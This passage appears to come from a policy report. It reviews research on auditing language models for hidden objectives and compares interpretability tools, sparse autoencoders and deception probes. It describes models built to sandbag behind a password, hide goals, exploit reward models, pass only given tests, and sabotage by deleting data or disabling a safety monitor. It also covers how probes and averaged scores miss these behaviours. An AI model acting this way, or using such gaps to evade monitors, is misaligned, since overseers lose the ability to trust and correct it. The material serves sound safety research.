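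Errors in credit explanations also have different consequences from errors in deception tests. If a method gives the right reasons for 950 of 1,000 rejected applicants, most of them benefit, and the other 50 are little worse off than with no explanation. A deception test that catches 95% of deceptive models is also valuable, but one dangerous model that passes could harm many people who relied on the result.

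LIME and SHAP also do not transfer well to language models. A credit model has a limited set of named inputs, such as income and debt. Applied to a language model, the same tools could show which words in a prompt most affected an answer, but not whether the model had a hidden aim.

The CFPB's rule on complex models would also affect frontier developers very differently from lenders. A lender that cannot explain its model can switch to a simpler one, though it may be less accurate. A frontier developer has no fully explainable model of similar ability to switch to, so a duty to explain the model or stop using it would amount to a ban. Some legislators may want a ban, but they would have to justify it by the danger of the models, because the case for giving consumers explanations would not be enough.

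## Audits of models with hidden objectives

Nobody can directly check a claim about all of a language model's behaviour, so researchers test auditing methods on faults they planted themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model and keeps it secret while other people try to find it, so the researchers can count what the auditors miss. These games give some evidence that auditors need access to a model's internals. But better ways of questioning the model have often worked at least as well as internal access, and some of the most useful internal access had little to do with interpretability.

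### A model that exploited its graders

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, describes the best-known auditing game. The team trained a model to pursue and conceal a specific objective, which was to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training.

Another team later rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. According to *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the team trained the copy on synthetic documents and examples of the behaviour. To stop it from disclosing its objective, they also used preference training, which makes the better of two answers more likely. The copy ended up with dozens of related behaviours that all served one hidden goal.

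*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the original model found its objective. Those three teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques used in the audits, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features.

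This result strongly supports giving auditors more than chat access to a model. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams had access to both the training data and the model's internals. If the training data contain documents about the biases of reward models, a team can find them with a text search, without examining any activations. The success of three out of four teams therefore doesn't show how much the sparse autoencoders helped. It also doesn't show how often auditors would raise false alarms, since every team audited a model with a fault.

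### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's researchers therefore began to use AI agents as auditors. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote that they wanted a better method than their audit of Claude Opus 4 because audits take a lot of researchers' time and it is hard to know whether an audit has caught everything.

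AuditBench consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some versions on sample conversations that demonstrate it and others on fictional documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The weaker method trains the model on evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalises confessions.

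The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

| Tools besides ordinary chat | Access | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
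| User sampling with generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Best white-box tool | White-box | 44% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The figure for the best white-box tool comes from Shenoy and colleagues, and the other figures come from Sheshadri and colleagues. In text completion, the model continues a passage without the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. All three helped only when a second AI model generated many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

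The white-box tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, with the same training against confession, the tools changed the rate by less than one percentage point. With the stronger training against confession, the agent's success rate was nearly four points lower with the tools than with ordinary chat on both kinds of model.

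Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in one case. Some models were selectively sceptical of AI regulation, and with one version the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. Using sparse autoencoders, it succeeded in 8 runs, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs using activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 using either prefilling or text completion with generated prompts.

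A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the auditor. Some of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given test cases. The sparse autoencoders found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent saw these features but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering the models towards honesty was worse, because they often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

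In AuditBench, an agent using the best tool still missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs, even though a run counted as a success if any one of ten guesses was right. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often an agent would report one in a model that has none.

### Training a model to describe itself

Shenoy and colleagues trained hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a small set of additional weights, called an introspection adapter, that made all of these versions describe their behaviour when prompted. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new version of the model and prompt it to describe what it has learned.

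On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion, so the adapter's lead may be only about one percentage point. The adapter also revealed 16 of 52 behaviours in the copy of Marks's model, compared with two without it. However, the model's answers never included its aim of pleasing reward models, so an auditor would have learned about the odd habits but not the reason for them.

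An auditor needs the weights to use this method, but it changes the model and then relies on what the model writes about itself, so it isn't interpretability in the usual sense. It also works only on versions of a model that already have a trained adapter, so an outside auditor would need the developer's help or a lot of computing power.

### Models that hide their abilities

Britain's AI Security Institute ran a harder auditing game in 2025 with FAR.AI, a research organisation. One team built five models, two of which sandbagged (deliberately did badly on tests) unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three were harmless, but the team gave two of them odd habits to confuse the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports how confident the auditors were that each model was sandbagging.

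| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tests | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with many double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a smaller model | 95% | 95% |

An assessment counted as correct if the auditors put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a model that was sandbagging, or at 50% or less for a harmless one. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and train deception probes. They assessed one of the five models correctly, raised false alarms about three harmless models, and missed Cedar, a sandbagger that they recommended as the only model fit for deployment. The scoring rule probably encouraged them to exaggerate their confidence,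 but they also ranked the models poorly.

The auditors would have done better if they had relied on the probes. The team had trained the probes on true and false statements that a model made while pretending to be honest or dishonest. Cedar's scores were high across many tests, more consistently than any other model's. But the auditors could not tell whether the probes were detecting deception, so they gave the scores little weight.

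The auditors had some reason to be cautious. As the team that built the models had expected, double negatives also set off the probes, causing false alarms on Baobab. Maple's scores looked high because the auditors had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared when researchers later used a larger set. On Oak, the probe failed to distinguish sandbagging from honest effort. The auditors had noticed that this probe was unreliable, because its scores didn't rise when they told the model to sandbag.

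In the second phase the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They took one correct solution to a test question, trained a model on it repeatedly, and checked whether the model's score on the whole test jumped. Cedar's score did, and the auditors identified the model. They ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking tests, where it would have raised the score by about 35 percentage points. But harmless models' scores sometimes rose too, once by 10 points. The auditors finished with two correct answers, one miss and two false alarms, which is slightly worse than guessing.

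Training on a correct answer restored the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models, although it could not reliably identify which models were sandbagging. This supports the suggestion in the EU's Code of Practice to use further training to stop a model from underperforming in tests. An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to know whether it was sandbagging.

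After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on Cedar and Oak. They found active features related to programming errors, hedging and refusal, but disagreed about whether these would have helped the auditors. On the same tests, the most active feature in the original Llama model was about refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. An auditor could easily have taken this for a sign of sandbagging.

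Shenoy and colleagues later applied an introspection adapter to the two sandbagging models. These models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag, but they never described their actual behaviour correctly. Adding sandbagging examples to the adapter's training had improved its results on these two models, so it might do worse on new ones.

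### Sabotage that a human found by reading

Auditors do much better when a model makes no effort to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions of Claude that Anthropic trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor. In an entirely behavioural audit, an AI agent tested these and two harmless versions in about 2,100 conversations per model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly.

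The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, and usually scored those conversations correctly. But averaging over thousands of conversations hid this evidence, partly because the harmless versions also misbehaved occasionally. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A developer that published only average scores could therefore honestly report nothing unusual about a model that had written about its plans to sabotage the company.

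### Models that cannot or will not explain themselves

Interpretability should be most useful when a model's own explanation of its decisions is missing or false. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 small models that made yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, much as a credit model does. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. Some models also learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a false rule based on entirely different fields, and the rest learned no explanation.

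An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others, with or without an interpretability tool. When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box method. When the explanations were missing or false, methods that used gradients to score each prompt field's effect on the decision raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which fields were in the prompt and their values, and showed little about which fields the model had used.

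*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for faults that nobody had planted. The researchers searched real conversations for surprising behaviour and then edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had apparently misled the model, because it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

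The researchers then gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. They tried activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, and a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. On both models tested, the agent was no more accurate with any of these tools than when it read the conversation alone. The tools often detected both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the descriptions in ordinary language stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

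This test did not allow steering, because changing the activations would have been close to running the experiment the agent had to predict. The results therefore apply to auditors who can only read a model's internals. Barez and colleagues consider it an open challenge to make interpretability tools clearly useful to AI auditors.

### Whether planted faults are realistic

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that interpretability tools did better in earlier games because training a model intensively on one odd behaviour leaves traces that are present even when the prompt is unrelated. If a model has learned to keep a particular word secret, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but appears nowhere in the conversation. With an ordinary fault like the one in Gemma, the cause is already in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place. Sheshadri and colleagues accept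 that their models may be unrealistically easy to audit because of such traces.

Szablewski and colleagues tried to make planted faults more realistic. They trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and used up to seven training methods for each quirk. Because a stronger quirk is easier to find, they adjusted the training until the models showed their quirks about equally often. The most realistic method added the quirk to the model's original preference training instead of teaching it afterwards.

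Quirks produced by this method were often harder to find with activation oracles, steering and two kinds of lens. They were generally much harder still to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. The other training methods had no consistent order of difficulty. A high detection rate on one set of planted quirks may therefore depend more on how they were planted than on the tool. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid information that the researchers left them out of the main results.

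But unrealistic training can also make a fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a fault often damages a model in other ways. The Pando models scored 85.7% as well as the original model in conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell from the original's. Wang and colleagues repaired much of the damage in 80 of them with preference training. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most.

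Wang and colleagues also tested 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, and the logit lens again worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. The two teams mean different things by realism, which is why this result seems to contradict the finding that realistic models are harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues changed when and how the model learned its quirk, while Wang and colleagues looked at how much else the training had damaged. Both teams studied models with only one or two billion parameters, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

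To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues propose averaging the weights of the faulty model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(faulty)

When q = 1, the model keeps the full fault and all the damage to its other abilities, and when q = 0 it has neither. A value in between can keep most of the fault while restoring those abilities. This method was used on models with biases that a medical AI might plausibly pick up in ordinary training, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women.

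Their results also weaken an argument for Pando. Zhong and colleagues reason that tools that perform poorly on simple planted rules are unlikely to work on real faults. This is plausible, but if damage to the models made the logit lens perform worse, the test was harder for it than they assumed.

Taylor and colleagues think that planted faults could make real sandbagging look either harder or easier to uncover than it is. Their models had learned when to underperform and never had to reason about it, whereas a real sandbagger might reveal its plan in its chain of thought. But the training that easily restored Cedar's abilities might work less well on a real sandbagger.

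Auditors in a game also expect to find something, which can lead them to flag a harmless model. Yew was the auditors' own harmless reference model with extra layers that did nothing. Because it looked larger, they expected it to be more capable, took its ordinary mistakes for deliberate underperformance, and ended up 95% confident that it was sandbagging. In a routine audit, missing a real problem may be the more likely error, since most models will probably be harmless and the auditor's client would prefer a clean finding.

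### What the games imply for reporting laws

The games are stronger evidence for a duty to give auditors access than for a duty to use interpretability. The most useful kinds of access were seeing the training data, training the model further, and prompting it without the chat format. A law that only let auditors read activations would leave out all three. The European Commission's powers and S. 2938 could provide at least some of this access, but the state laws give regulators no right to it.

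Disclosure rules that let developers choose their evidence would allow very selective reports. Text completion with generated prompts found 86.6% of the planted behaviours in the easiest group of AuditBench models, but 58.0% overall. A developer could truthfully publish the 86.6% figure alongside a report that the tool found no hidden behaviours in its own model, although nobody knows which group a real model would resemble. For this reason, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways.

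The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Marks co-authored most of these studies, including the sandbagging game and Anthropic's audit of its own saboteur models. Several of the studies report poor results for interpretability tools that Anthropic helped to develop, which makes deliberate bias in favour of those tools less likely. But a regulator that wanted to check such results independently would have to find auditors outside this group and persuade developers to give them access.

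## Sparse autoencoders and deception probes against simpler tests

Sparse autoencoders gave the auditors in these games little help, but some auditors may have misread good evidence. Researchers have therefore also tested autoencoders on tasks with known answers, where nobody has to interpret the output. The autoencoders usually did worse than linear probes, which are much simpler. Linear probes have separated honest from deceptive answers well in experiments, but nobody has enough examples of real deception to show that the probes would catch it in practice.

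### What the two methods compute

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of its m dictionary directions in amounts a₁ to aₘ. The result is a reconstruction of the vector, written ĥ. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss function, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. In the notation used here, it is

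L = average of [ ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ) ]

The average runs over all the activation vectors in the training data. The reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖², is the sum of the squared differences between the corresponding numbers in the two vectors. The amounts are never negative, so their sum measures how much the reconstruction uses the dictionary. The researchers choose λ, which sets how strongly that sum is penalised. A higher λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction less accurate.

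Suppose h is (2, 2) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and roughly (0.71, 0.71). Two units of each of the first two directions reproduce h exactly, with a penalty of 4λ. Using 2.83 units of the third direction alone gives the same result with a penalty of only 2.83λ, so training favours it. The formula has no term for whether a direction matches a concept that the model uses. Researchers hope that the description of the activations with the lowest penalty will also be the one that uses the model's own concepts.

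A linear probe has a much simpler formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here p is the estimated probability that the property is present, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The weighted sum is w·h, b shifts it up or down, and e is about 2.718. With h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total w·h + b is 1.5 and p is about 0.82. Statisticians call this logistic regression.

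Most of the studies below measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random example with the target property higher than a random example without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. AUROC does not depend on an alarm threshold, so a regulator cannot use it to work out how many cases the probe would miss in use.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results on sparse autoencoders. The team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether the method could do anything useful that others could not. They tested it on recognising prompts from users who intend harm.

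The team deliberately made the task hard. Some harmful prompts came with a jailbreak, text meant to get round a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts were disguised with dangerous text but only asked, for example, how many words it had. The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training. It expected autoencoders to do best on these unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

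A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the reconstruction ĥ instead of the original vector h. On unfamiliar prompts, performance fell by about 0.05, so a harmful prompt would score below a harmless one in about 1 pair in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000. The reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent that was in h. On familiar test prompts, performance fell by only about 0.002, so a developer that tested only those prompts would hardly have noticed the loss.

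The autoencoder was more useful for checking the data. Its features revealed that only the harmless prompts in an early version of the dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team fixed this before the comparison, and the fix probably helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they still recommend them for exploring unexplained behaviour. They did not treat their result as decisive, because "harmful intent" may not be a single concept inside the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have no single feature for it.

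### The same comparison on 113 datasets

A larger comparison reached much the same result, which makes it less likely that the first result came from an unlucky choice of task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. To imitate someone who has to choose a method without seeing the final test, they picked the probe that did best on a validation set for each dataset, then measured it on separate test data. They did this once with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, and once with autoencoder probes added to the choice.

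With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding it to the candidates slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then looked for conditions that might favour autoencoders. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and corrupted up to half the labels. Autoencoders gave no meaningful average advantage in any of these conditions.

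The sparse autoencoder features also generalised poorly. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English prompts. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, it scored 0.64, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. A developer that searched for a feature labelled "deception" could have the same problem without knowing it.

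An earlier study from Anthropic found a slight advantage for autoencoders. It combined each feature's values across the whole prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used only the last token. When they also combined values across tokens, the share of datasets on which the autoencoder probe did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the plain probes still used only one token, and the share fell to 8.7% once the researchers added plain probes that could learn which tokens to use. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a recurring pattern in the project, in which promising results for autoencoders disappeared whenever the team worked hard on the alternative.

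One partial exception involved a well-known collection of sentences labelled for grammar. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels, and on those sentences a single autoencoder feature agreed with the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. But logistic regression could also identify many of the same labelling errors.

After these comparisons, the one strong argument left for sparse autoencoders is that they need no labels, so they might reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for. Unlike tests on labelled datasets, auditing games can measure this advantage, and they showed it to be small.

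### Plausible features from a network that has learned nothing

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how easy its features are to understand. A language model describes each feature and then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. Accurate predictions give the feature a high interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested these metrics on models that could not have learned any concepts. They used Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. They then trained autoencoders on the randomized models' activations. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from the trained models. The scores fell close to chance only when the researchers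 gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared.

That last result helps explain the others. A random network turns the word "Texas" into similar numbers each time, even though it cannot work out that Dallas is in Texas. So an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on that word, and the description "mentions of Texas" will predict the feature's activity well. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while features from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Trained models therefore contain something more than random ones, which the usual score does not measure.

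Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact but gave the autoencoder's dictionary random directions, which training could change only slightly. On Gemma 2 2B, this restricted autoencoder came close to the ordinary one on all four standard measures.

| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Directions kept near their random start |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
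| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most because it concerns steering. The editing test changes features so that the model, for example, places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. A successful edit therefore does not show that the model itself uses those features.

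"Near" is a loose description here, because training could still turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room to learn in a space of 2,304 dimensions. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the editing score dropped to about 0.6 and reconstruction to 0.58. Training the directions therefore helped, although a half-random dictionary scores nearly as well as a trained one on the four measures.

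In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. They found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. If a model rarely deceives people, an autoencoder would be especially likely to miss any feature for deception.

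### One network, thousands of explanations

A working explanation of a network may not be the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

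The researchers found 85 different parts of the network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly on its own. These parts had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each in terms of simple logical steps, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The researchers also started from two candidate procedures and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as each procedure predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. Most of the explanations were incompatible with one another.

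When Méloux and colleagues widened the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem. These are toy networks, and the researchers accept that large language models may behave differently, but think anyone who claims so should show why.

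They also discuss whether it matters that several explanations can be equally accurate. If an explanation correctly predicts what a model will do and how to change it, an engineer may not care that other explanations would too. Similarly, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and make the same predictions.

The choice between rival explanations matters for a safety claim when they predict different behaviour in untested cases. Suppose a model refuses every dangerous request during an evaluation. It may refuse because it detects the danger or because it detects the evaluation. Both explanations fit the results, but they predict very different behaviour after release. A developer that reports the first explanation should also report which alternatives it considered and what experiment ruled them out.

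### Replies and better methods

Korznikov and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues both say they have not refuted sparse autoencoders. They mainly criticise the tests, and several researchers have responded by trying to improve the tests or the autoencoders.

One known fault of sparse autoencoders is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. A feature for American states might respond to Ohio and Utah but not to Texas, which has its own feature. An absorbed "deception" feature could likewise miss a particular kind of lie. Smith and colleagues say a design called the Matryoshka autoencoder makes substantial progress on absorption. But it was one of the three designs that recovered only 7–9% of the rare and common features in the artificial data. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight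 designs from 2023 and 2024, including Matryoshka, and found only a slight improvement over time, which could have been due to chance.

Smith and colleagues changed the loss function to discourage features that are active on a large share of tokens, since these often make no sense. This removed most of them and made reconstruction only slightly worse. They also recommend giving frequently active features more weight in the interpretability score. Otherwise an autoencoder could score well by having thousands of interpretable features that are rarely active, even if a few incomprehensible ones accounted for most of the activations.

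The half-random autoencoders may be a useful check, because a new design that clearly outperformed them would give better evidence that it had learned something about the model. Heap and colleagues similarly want researchers to routinely run their methods on random models and to measure how abstract the features are.

Steering also competes with simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, on which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. They argue that new methods should have to beat such alternatives.

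### Probes for deception

Linear probes performed well in these comparisons, which makes them the obvious candidate for detecting deception. The best-known attempt is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, published in February 2025 by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. A peer-reviewed version by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues followed, titled *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025).

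The team trained logistic regression probes on Llama 3.3 70B with two simple datasets. In one, the instructions told the model to be honest or deceptive, and in the other, the model responded to short role-playing scenarios. The team then tested the probes in more realistic situations, including ones where the model hid insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* reports that a linear probe distinguished deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. When the alarm threshold was set so that only 1% of ordinary chat responses exceeded it, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers called probes promising for monitoring but not yet a robust defence.

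A false-alarm rate of 1% is high for a system that handles millions of conversations. If 100 out of a million responses were deceptive, the probe would catch 95 to 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so just under 1% of its alarms would be real. A company could still use the probe to choose which conversations a slower and more accurate monitor should read.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that recognises high-stakes conversations, such as requests for investment advice. The probe rivalled language models trained specifically as monitors while using up to a million times less computing power. The paper also reports that, of Apollo's probes, logistic regression was the best at separating deceptive responses from unrelated text, outperforming probes built on sparse autoencoder features.

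Autoencoder features did even worse in *The Secret Agenda* (2025). In one scenario, models clearly lied for strategic reasons, and using features automatically labelled as related to deception failed to prevent the lying. The labels may have been wrong, or the models may have spread the relevant computation over many features. The researchers found clearer patterns in an insider trading scenario, so success in one setting did not carry over to the other.

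The reported figures also do not show whether a probe detects anything that a careful reader of the transcript would miss. A commenter in an online discussion of *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* argued that probes which struggle to beat such a reader are not delivering what people hoped for from interpretability. Using a probe to detect lies that are obvious from the text saves labour, but a regulator could detect those lies without white-box access.

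*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, November 2025) tested this harder case. Its seven datasets contain lies and honest answers from four open models, and vary in why the model lies and what it lies about. The black-box and white-box detectors it tested consistently failed on certain types of lie, especially when the transcript alone did not show whether the model was lying, which is when a developer would most need a probe.

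### Why real examples are scarce

To measure a deception probe's miss rate, researchers need responses they know to be deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, November 2025) argues that researchers lack such responses. It considers several workarounds and finds them valuable but insufficient.

To call a model's false statement deceptive, someone has to know that the model represented the truth and said something else in order to mislead. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle may have learned the wrong date, or may be answering as a character in a story. Asking the model about its motives only produces more text from the same system, whereas a human suspect's answer can be checked against other evidence about that person's life.

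Researchers therefore usually create the deception themselves. If they tell a model to lie, they know that the answer is false and why the model gave it. But the model is then following an instruction, which may look quite different inside the network from misleading someone to achieve its own aim. If they train a model to deceive, the result may be as unrealistic as other planted faults. If they only build a situation that encourages lying, they have to judge from the transcript whether the model lied, so their examples will leave out the best-hidden lies.

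This also makes it hard to tell what a probe has learned. In Apollo's first dataset, the deceptive examples all followed an instruction to deceive, so a probe could partly be detecting the instruction. Three possible probes would behave differently on the following examples.

| What the model does | Detects deception | Detects the topic | Detects role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a fictional trader, hides an insider trade | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
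| As a fictional trader, admits the trade | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Explains the law on insider trading | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Writes a lying villain for a novelist | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Secretly fails a chemistry test | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

All three would do well in a test that compared the first row with ordinary conversations about cooking or travel, so a false-alarm rate from unrelated chat is not enough. Apollo's comparison of deceptive with honest responses is better evidence because it can expose a probe that only detects the topic, but it covers a small number of scenarios. In the British sandbagging game, double negatives were enough to trigger the auditors' deception probes on a harmless model.

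### Three views of the evidence

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue against relying on attempts to explain models from their smallest parts upwards. They compare AI models with complex systems such as the weather, whose behaviour people cannot reduce to a few simple mechanisms. They point to a decade of methods that attracted excitement and then disappointed, including sparse autoencoders. They would put more effort into top-down work, which looks for patterns across many activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

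The results above support much of this criticism. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simpler method on most tasks, and a toy network had thousands of circuit explanations. But linear probes already work from the top down, and some of the training data for Apollo's probes came from earlier research that Hendrycks co-authored. His criticism is therefore much stronger against autoencoders and circuit tracing than against interpretability as a whole. Circuit tracing has also had narrow successes, such as the swap of Texas for California. Researchers may be unable to explain a model completely even if they can explain many small parts of its behaviour.

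Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and took part in both 2025 comparisons. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), he argues that no current approach, white-box or black-box, can establish with high reliability that a model is safe. He still thinks interpretability is worth having as one of several layers of defence.

How much a layer adds depends on whether it catches different cases from the others. Suppose a behavioural test and a probe each catch 70 of 100 deceptive models. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss only about 9 models (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). If both miss the same 30 models, the probe adds nothing. *Liars' Bench* found that detectors did worst on lies that also leave no sign in the text, so probes and behavioural tests may miss many of the same cases. Nanda's position is the best supported of the three, but it depends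 on measurements of this overlap, which few studies provide.

Optimists about interpretability start from the limits of behavioural testing. Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment concerns what a model is trying to achieve, so nobody can fully establish it without interpretability. They add that some faults, such as invented facts and hidden biases, persist as models grow, and that behavioural tests can detect these faults but not explain them. Amodei has said he hopes interpretability will detect most problems by 2027.

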